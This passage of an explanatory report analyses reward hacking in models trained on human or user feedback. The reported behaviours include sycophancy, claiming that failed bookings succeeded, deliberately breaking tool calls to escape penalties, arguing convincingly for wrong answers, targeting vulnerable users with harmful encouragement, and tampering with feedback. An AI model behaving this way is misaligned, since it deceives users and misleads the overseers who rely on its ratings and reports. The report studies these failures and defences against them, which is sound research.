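Reward-model scores were lower with Dynalize in both tasks, as one would expect if some of the extra score had come from exploits. In one conversation, when a patient said that irritation "kinda took over", the model trained on the reward model alone answered with several paragraphs and a bulleted list of techniques, whereas the Dynalize model briefly asked what that had looked like. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other judges found similar or larger gaps.

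The improvement is substantial but incomplete. Scores still slipped from their peaks, and counselling replies still averaged almost two of the listed flaws, compared with more than four without penalties. The method also can't counter an exploit until it appears. The "Okay" habit spread just as fast under Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered it.

The penalties can also be wrong. A second check is supposed to reject duplicates, but the counselling list still ended up with several overlapping entries about explaining why a technique works. One helpful explanation could therefore lose 0.5 more than once, when average scores were only about 1. The judge is also a model, so a policy could learn to exploit its mistakes, and this might matter more with a longer run or a stronger policy than it did in 200 steps.

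### What a second reward term changes

Most of these experiments trained or selected on a reward model alone. In a combined reward, the other term can offset the gain from an exploit, but only if the exploit lowers that term. Suppose the feedback weight λ is 0.2 and a coding assistant finds a trick that raises H by 2, adding 0.4 to its reward. If the trick also lowers its chance of passing the tests by 0.5, training will discourage it. But if the trick is to pad the final report, which doesn't affect the tests, the assistant keeps the full 0.4.

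A second reward term can do more if it measures the same qualities as the first. Wang and Xiong had a language model explain why annotators' preferred responses were better, and condensed the explanations into a short list of rules. During training, a judge checks each response against the rules, and the share it satisfies is added to the reward model's score. The model trained with this reward kept its win rate after step 52, when two of the baselines declined. In a separate length-adjusted test against GPT-4, it won 21.6% of comparisons, compared with 16.8% for the best baseline.

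The scale and wording seem to account for much of this. Wang and Xiong multiplied the rule reward by ten to put it on a similar scale to the reward model's scores, and told the judge to accept only concise responses. Two simpler versions that lacked one or both of these features had win rates of 14.5% and 16.5%, no better than the best baseline. The rules also came from the same kind of preference data as the reward model, so a bias in the labels could enter both terms.

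A second reward term can also hide the damage. In the worked curve, moving from the peak to d = 8 lowers true approval by 0.45, which reduces the true combined value of the assistant's work by 0.09 at λ = 0.2. If its pass rate rises from 50% to 70% over the same period, the true combined value still goes up by 0.11. The combined reward rises even more, because predicted approval is still climbing. Someone watching the total would see steady progress and keep training, although the reports are getting worse. Stopping optimisation of the feedback term alone earlier would have kept the better code without that loss.

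## What happened when user reactions were added to training

Most of the experiments on over-optimisation used a model in place of human judges. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, have trained commercial products on the reactions of real users. All three have reported that unwanted behaviour followed.

### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues looked for a user reaction that showed whether people found Meta's chatbot worth using. They compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week. A heart reaction rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is only a correlation, but the researchers chose hearts partly because of it.

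Meta trained its reward model, P[Love], on a million conversations, a tenth of which had received a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation couldn't show how well P[Love] would predict hearts for a policy trained to maximise P[Love].

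The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and only the weight on hearts differed.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
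| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

According to the paper's introduction, hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". But in the paper's own results, helpfulness fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, and both versions broke safety rules slightly more often on adversarial prompts.

The percentages are hard to interpret, though, because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. The moderate version's loss of 0.07 is slight, since a response that scores 0.07 lower than another has a 48% predicted chance of winning a comparison. The aggressive version's loss of 0.25 is modest but real, and corresponds to a 44% chance.

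### Why the chatbot said goodbye

In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation. The heart may be a reaction to the whole conversation, but P[Love] learned to associate it with the last message.

Training then sampled four responses to each prompt and reinforced the one that ranked highest. Only rank among the four mattered, so a farewell could be reinforced even though almost all farewells receive no heart. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

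Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But with a weight of just 0.1, the rate at which the moderate version used "bye" had risen more than 60% of the way to the aggressive version's rate. The difference seems to be that the moderate version didn't repeat itself in a way that readers of individual conversations would notice.

The farewells explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" still earn hearts at twice the average rate, two more in every hundred would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from a warmer tone. The researchers found that responses had become more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and that hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users may well have valued the warmth, which would make it a trade-off rather than a hack. P[Love] was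 poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so it offered no protection if the warmer tone made responses less accurate.

P[Love] correctly predicted the direction of the change. Its average score rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Real users reward well-timed farewells, but saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello seems more likely to come from an error in the reward model.

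Meta's weights also worked differently from λ in a simple sum because each reward model had its own prompts: instructions and reasoning problems for helpfulness, adversarial requests for safety, and ordinary production conversations for hearts. The researchers separated the prompts because hearts and safety were negatively correlated, as users seldom react warmly to a refusal. As a result, the helpfulness model didn't score the ordinary conversations, so a premature farewell there lost no reward for being unhelpful. As in DeepSeek-R1's training, the rewards affected each other only because they trained the same network. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

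### Meta's later caution about user signals

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how another team at Meta restricted its use of such signals. The team develops the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It trained models to predict user reactions, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, but concluded that these models were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning.

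Like the hearts, thumbs up clustered at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. Users also tended to give a thumbs up to the chatbot's final answer but not to its early clarifying questions. The models therefore favoured long answers over questions.

Other errors came from the context. Romantic role-play and image generation had different ratios of positive to negative reactions, so a reward model could predict a reaction from the topic without judging the response. Relying on the topic can't favour one response over another when both answer the same prompt, but it means the model has learned less about quality than its accuracy suggests.

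The failure of one release, version 12, contributed to the team's decision. A reward model scored version 12's responses above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual 50–65%, but in only 43.7% on internal conversations. In a live test, active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues blame overfitting to the user conversations in the reward model's training data. The main reward came from annotators' preferences, so the failure is not clear evidence against training on user reactions.

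The team now uses predictions of thumbs ratings and of whether users will continue the conversation only to help rank sampled responses, and trains the chatbot to imitate the highest-ranked ones. This still selects for predicted approval, but less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

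The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

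Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts. The company also ran A/B tests, which gave the new version to only some users, and those users seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

Some expert testers were uneasy about the update despite the positive figures. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and its hands-on testing didn't explicitly look for it. The company went with the positive figures over the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later described as the wrong decision.

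The A/B tests were not fully independent of the training, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were part of the new reward and were also among the reactions OpenAI measured in the tests. If users give a thumbs up to flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well on both the reward and the tests.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but flattery may also keep people coming back. Whether users return each day is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs up, and HH reportedly did well on it.

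### What caused the flattery

The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial individually. Its "early assessment" is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable responses, probably amplified the shift.

Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose flattery lowers a response's primary reward by 0.25, and each of three changes adds 0.1 to the reward for flattery. Flattery still lowers the total reward with one or two of the changes, but raises it by 0.05 with all three. Testing each change alone would reveal no problem, and removing any one of the three would fix the combination, so calling any single change the cause would be misleading.

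An ablation, in which developers retrain the model with one change left out, could show whether something like this happened, but OpenAI has not published one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer diagnosis, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. This fits the company's account, but it comes from the same internal investigation, and outsiders can't check it.

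OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the late-March version that OpenAI restored. OpenAI didn't add the additional thumbs reward until April, so that reward can't explain all the sycophancy. But in its first statement, OpenAI describes thumbs as a routine part of how it teaches its models, so the March version may have learned from them in some other way.

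OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports the kind of analysis that is missing for GPT-4o. Later models had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, so the company compared training outputs with and without these words for the same tasks. One reward, designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of datasets. This reward was for style rather than user reactions, but developers could use the same method to check whether a thumbs reward favors flattering responses over plain ones.

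In the goblin study, OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, yet mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions. Even with Meta's separate prompt sets, a reward for warm farewells in casual chat could similarly affect answers to other requests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company later trained against sycophancy by scoring responses for it and using the score as a reward signal. The average score on its offline test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early live tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large reductions, but a model trained this way may still be sycophantic in subtler ways that the scorer misses.

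OpenAI continued to use user signals. GPT-5 launched with a router, a component that chooses which model answers each request. OpenAI trained the router continuously on users' preferences, when they switched models, and measured correctness.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without permission. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise, though Pearl does not connect the problems to user feedback.

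### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, edits files and runs commands for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains the agent on users' responses. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It releases the new version if there are no significant regressions on Cursor's benchmarks. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

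The speed matters because the rewards are noisy and each update therefore needs a lot of data. The data are most useful when they come from the version being updated, and training on feedback about older versions would increase the risk of over-optimisation.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, adding user reactions to training increased the persistence of the agent's edits in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Responses were also 10.3% faster. But Jackson and colleagues describe two occasions when Composer learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work.

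The first case of reward hacking involved tool calls, the structured commands with which an agent reads a file or runs a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then received no negative reward for failing. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and treating them as negative examples.

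In the second case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so code it didn't write could not lower its reward. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask them never reversed. Unchecked, the editing rate would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but Jackson and colleagues do not give the new formula.

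### How missing data becomes a reward

An agent can learn to escape a penalty even if nobody rewards the escape. Suppose a successful edit earns +1 and a failed one −1. If the chance of success is p, an attempt earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Discarding an example has the same effect on training here as a reward of 0, so a broken call is better than an attempt whenever the chance of success, p, is below 0.5. At p = 0.2, an attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes attempts less probable. The agent's other options, including the broken call, become more probable because all the probabilities must add up to 1. Once a broken call earns −1, as a failed attempt does, an attempt is better whenever p is above 0.

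The same calculation applies to clarifying questions, but they can't be penalised in the same way. A question that raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8 is worth asking, while one that only postpones a risky edit is not. A reward of 0 for every question doesn't distinguish between them, and neither would −1.

Discarding failures can also make the results look better. Suppose an agent has a 90% success rate on 50 easy tasks and a 20% success rate on 50 hard ones. If it attempts all of them, it completes 55 out of 100. If it breaks its tool call on every hard task and those runs are discarded, it completes only 45, but its success rate in the remaining data is 90%.

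A similar issue arises with runs that exceed the maximum length, which some researchers exclude from training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites one study in which excluding them made outputs grow too quickly, as one would expect if a very long response could escape a bad score. In small tests, Cursor saw no benefit from excluding these runs and kept them in.

Products can have the same problem without reinforcement learning. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) tested a filter that withheld some of a programming tool's suggestions. Users accepted a larger share of the suggestions they saw, but the tool completed a smaller share of their code. Someone who measured only the acceptance rate would have missed that decline.

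Withholding a suggestion is often the right choice, so developers need to know which ones the model withholds. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) measures how often the model makes no edit in cases where users had rejected an edit, and compares this, as a ratio, with how often it makes no edit where they had accepted one. Reinforcement learning improved the ratio, which suggests that the model had become more selective, not just more cautious.

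### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in training on live feedback, but also more likely to be caught. In a simulated task, an agent that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object if the agent doesn't do it. If the reward captures what users want, they add, raising it produces a better model by definition. They also treat each attempted hack as evidence of a bug to fix.

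Simulated tasks are open to reward hacking. For Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from working software and trained the agent to rebuild them, rewarding it for passing tests. The company reports that creating such tasks at scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking. A user who wanted a working feature might have noticed a workaround that the tests accepted.

In *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), training a video recommender on direct user feedback increased watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training with a reward model. The report argues that direct signals reduce reward hacking because they reflect real preferences. But the earlier system could sample recommendations for only 1% of users when it trained with the reward model, which may account for some of the difference. Watch time also doesn't measure whether people were glad they had watched.

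The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and it failed to do so in both of Composer's hacks. Users could not penalise the broken calls because Cursor discarded those examples, and they could not reject an edit that Composer never made. Monitoring by Cursor's engineers exposed the problem in at least the second case. The A/B results have a similar weakness, since if an agent avoids difficult edits, a larger share of the edits it does make may persist.

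GPT-4o is a harder case for the argument, because the users in the A/B tests saw the flattery and seem to have liked it. Other users did expose the problem within two days of the full release, but they did so on social media, not through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used to train the model. GitHub's experience with Copilot was similar in one respect. GitHub learned from its second round of live experiments that matching earlier benchmark results and having clean online metrics were not enough to establish that a model was ready for release.

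With a five-hour cycle, Cursor can correct a faulty reward the same day, but an undetected fault can influence four or five updates in a day. According to its technical report, the company watches for new behaviour during training and adds rewards when necessary. For instance, it had seen the model leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or stop using any tool except the terminal.

### What each signal left out

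| Signal | What it recorded | What it left out | Behaviour that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts at Meta | A warm reaction to one message | Whether the conversation should have continued | Farewells and fewer follow-up questions |
| Thumbs at OpenAI | Whether users liked a response | Whether the praise or advice was sound | Flattery, probably with other causes |
| User responses at Cursor | Reactions to the agent's work | Invalid calls and edits not made | Broken calls and more clarifying questions |

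Follow-up questions became rarer at Meta, while clarifying questions became more common at Cursor. Meta labelled every message without a heart as 0, the lowest value, so a question that users answered but didn't react to counted as a failure, and a farewell scored higher. At Cursor, a bad edit could earn less than no edit, so asking a question was a safe choice. The effect of missing feedback depends on how the value assigned to it compares with what the agent could expect from other actions.

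Signals that miss different things can therefore also sometimes correct each other. From the signals they tested, Nie and colleagues kept predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs up and whether the user would continue the conversation. A premature farewell may raise the predicted chance of a thumbs up but should lower the predicted chance that the user continues. The two signals may not correct for flattery, which could raise both.

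## Influencing or misleading the people who give feedback

Feedback may reward bad work even when users mean every thumbs-up and the company records each one correctly. This happens when the agent influences what the people judging its work see, believe or want.

### What the judge cannot see

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. One robot that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to put its claw between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it was holding the ball. The judges answered honestly based on what the clips showed. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

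Suppose an attempt to grasp a ball succeeds 30% of the time, while hovering in front of the ball looks like a grasp 90% of the time. If the human-feedback term H is 1 whenever the clip looks successful, hovering earns 0.9 on average and grasping earns 0.3. If the agent also gets a task reward of 1 whenever a touch sensor detects a real grasp, grasping earns 0.3 + 0.3λ and hovering earns 0.9λ, where λ is the weight on H. Grasping then earns more as long as λ is below 0.5.

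A task reward can't discourage deception when the task fails whatever the agent does. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or carried on as if it had never tried to book. A task reward for completed bookings would have been 0 whether the chatbot lied or reported the error.

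### Persuading the judge of a wrong answer

People can also misjudge work they can see in full if they lack the time or skill to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes such mistakes more common.

The question-answering experiment used passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, a seven-billion-parameter Llama model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five people judged which answer was right, with three minutes per question and access to the passage. In the programming experiment, ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts. Each experiment covered 250 questions, and the judges didn't know whether an output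 came from the model before or after feedback training.

The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. They fitted one to people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated how people tested code in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

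| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in every setting, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

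The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas the original model sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' tests. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. A model trained on correctness itself misled people far less often.

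Later work casts doubt on how typical this training was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage.

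Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer Llama that could fit it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. The programming setup also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they didn't rerun the programming test, the task-specific test or the human study.

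An online version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that such truncation is common outside the best-funded laboratories. They also say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary feedback training has this effect, at least when the agent and the reward model have the information they need. It doesn't overturn the human results, because the people in the study had the passage and still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. The arguments the model learned by pleasing an uninformed judge also worked on better informed people who were short of time.

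*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with milder behaviour. It measured four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, while all four kinds became more common in a test about products for sale. The increases in misleading language were smaller on political questions, ranging from about 4% for paltering to 9.8% for weasel words.

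### Finding the users who are easiest to please

Williams and colleagues also tested whether an agent would treat some users differently. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, received a thumbs up or thumbs down, and trained on the most strongly rated conversations.

When every user rewarded harmful agreement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to endorse extreme political views, and to encourage drug use or violence in therapy-like conversations. The researchers then changed the therapy users so that only 2% rewarded encouragement to do something harmful and the rest rewarded good advice. The background information described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave the others appropriate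 advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions distinguished the two groups in other ways.

Such a small group is enough if the chatbot can tell its members apart from other users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and harmful encouragement gains one point from a susceptible user and loses one point with anyone else. If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, encouragement changes its average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training discourages it. If the chatbot can tell the groups apart, it can encourage only the susceptible users and raise its average reward by 0.02. With a smaller share of susceptible users, the chatbot would learn this more slowly, but encouraging them would still increase its reward.

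Paid annotators are harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its response. It may have a user's whole conversation and memories of earlier ones. A company that personalises its chatbot with user ratings is therefore giving the model the information it would need to exploit individual users.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, one of which was mixing standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did make the chatbot look safer on public tests, which could have given developers false confidence.

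The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In therapy and political conversations, the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline examples that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather at their destination. This is harder to recognise as an exploit, since a helpful assistant might say the same thing.

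The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm, so the experiment can't show how many real people would respond this way. The effect also appeared in other models, including a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Chandna and colleagues, one of whom also worked on this study, accept that optimising user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in 2025 showed that real users can reward flattery, but neither case is evidence that a product has learned to single out a vulnerable minority.

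### Changing what people want

Williams and colleagues also tested a setting in which users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users tried the harmful activity. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but it shows how an agent can raise its later ratings by changing the person who gives them.

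*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models this problem. The reward for an action is R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ represents a person's preferences at a given time, and s and s′ are the states before and after the action. Unlike in a standard reinforcement learning model, where one fixed function scores every action, the agent's actions can change θ. The same action may therefore score well under the person's later preferences and badly under their earlier ones.

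Suppose a news app has a reader who rates long investigations 4 and gossip 1. Over a few months, the app could give the reader a taste for gossip, which they would then rate 9. This change raises the score from 4 to 9 when judged by the reader's new preferences, but lowers it from 4 to 1 when judged by the old ones. Always using the old preferences would rule out this kind of manipulation, but it would also count against a music teacher whose pupil comes to love difficult pieces. The paper compares eight definitions of what an aligned agent should optimise, and finds that each can either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

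People may also have no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often construct their answers on the spot from the context. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets, the majority view of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The study did not test whether an agent can exploit this. But a response's wording is part of the context in which people judge it, so an agent could probably influence an opinion more easily while someone is still forming it.

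### Gaining by steering what the reward becomes

The agent has a further incentive to influence feedback if its reward function keeps changing in response to what people tell it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it. The paper gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. The child can get a reward of 10 as a banker but only 1 as a doctor. The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1.

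| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the goal is banking | 9 | 10 |
| Score if the goal is medicine | 0 | 1 |
| Goal the child adopts | Banking | Medicine |
| Reward the child receives | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 whichever goal is right, but the child asks the mother because that also makes banking the goal, which is easier. An agent that asks people for feedback could similarly choose whom to ask, or how to phrase the question, to get a goal that is easy to satisfy.

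The agent could also avoid asking the parents which goal to pursue. In a small simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", but an agent that hadn't asked gave the "banker" and "doctor" goals 50% weight each. It went straight for the banker's prize, which it valued at 4.9 (half of 10, minus a travel cost of 0.1). Under the doctor goal, this earned −0.1, whereas going straight for the doctor's prize would have earned 0.9.

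Armstrong and colleagues propose two conditions. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the reward function that it expects to learn, averaged over all possible outcomes:

Σ P(h | π) · e(h) is the same for every policy π

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, and e(h) is the average reward function that the agent would hold after that history. The child's learning process fails this condition because asking the mother always leads to banking and asking the father always leads to medicine.

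The condition isn't strict enough, however. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. With either choice, white's victory is the goal half the time, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent switches and plays to lose.

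The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning the right reward function depends only on facts about the world. The agent's actions can reveal those facts but can't alter them. For example, if both parents always agree, asking either one only reveals the answer.

To meet this condition, designers can define the goal counterfactually. An agent told to "maximise the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour" has an incentive to write the reward itself. It has no such incentive if the goal is to "maximise the reward that someone would have written if we had never turned you on", because writing a new message gives the agent no information about what the person would have written.

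The agent then has to estimate something that never happened, and the designers have to define the procedure precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that any process that lets people change the goal while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This conflicts with the advice to collect fresh labels as a policy changes. Fresh labels reduce over-optimisation, but collecting them also lets the agent's behaviour affect its next reward model. Their theory assumes an agent that can take this effect into account when planning. A policy trained against a frozen reward model can't get more reward in that round by influencing the next reward model.

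### Judging one action while carrying out another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, try to remove the agent's incentive to influence feedback without requiring anyone to notice the influence. They describe a personal assistant that learns to make its user easier to please. In ordinary training, the assistant acts, its action affects the user, and the affected user then rates that same action. Decoupled approval breaks this link in four steps:

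1. The agent samples an action a from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently samples a second action k from the same policy, as a question for the supervisor.
3. The supervisor rates how good k would be in the current situation, taking its long-term effects into account.
4. Training uses this rating to change the probability of k, and leaves a out of the update.

Suppose an assistant can give a plain answer, which deserves a rating of 1, or flatter the user, which deserves 0. Flattery puts the user in a good mood, which adds 5 to any rating they give. In ordinary training, flattery earns 5 and the plain answer earns 1. With decoupled approval, if the assistant currently flatters half the time, the good mood adds an average of 2.5 to the rating of whichever answer the user is asked about. The plain answer then earns 3.5 and flattery earns 2.5, so the plain answer leads by 1, the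 same as the difference between the ratings they deserve.

The general proof has the same form. If the influence adds c to the deserved rating δ(k), the average training update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)]

The term ∇log π(k) is the change to the network that makes k more probable. Because the agent samples a and k independently, the average of the product equals the product of the two averages. The average of ∇log π(k) over the policy's choices is zero, because probabilities must add up to 1, so the influence drops out of the average.

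The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented the agent's feedback, and the agent could change this feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
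| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had no reason to move the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidental disturbance. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval and optimising only the next rating. The agent then had no reason to seek out the blocks, but it still moved them when it came across them on the way to an apple. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. In a version that used Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

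The proof requires the influence to add the same amount to the supervisor's rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It seems especially unlikely to hold for chatbots, because a user has to read a response to rate it. If reading the flattering answer adds another 5 to its own rating, that answer gets 7.5 and the plain answer gets 3.5, so the protection fails. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer would defeat the protection in the same way.

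The method also depends on accurate approval. In the experiment, approval came from a network trained with access to the true rewards. Human supervisors would have to predict the results of actions that they never see the agent carry out, and could rate far fewer steps than the about 100 million that the agents took in the experiment.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deal with strategies that take several steps. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, training favours the action with the highest

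r_now + r_approval

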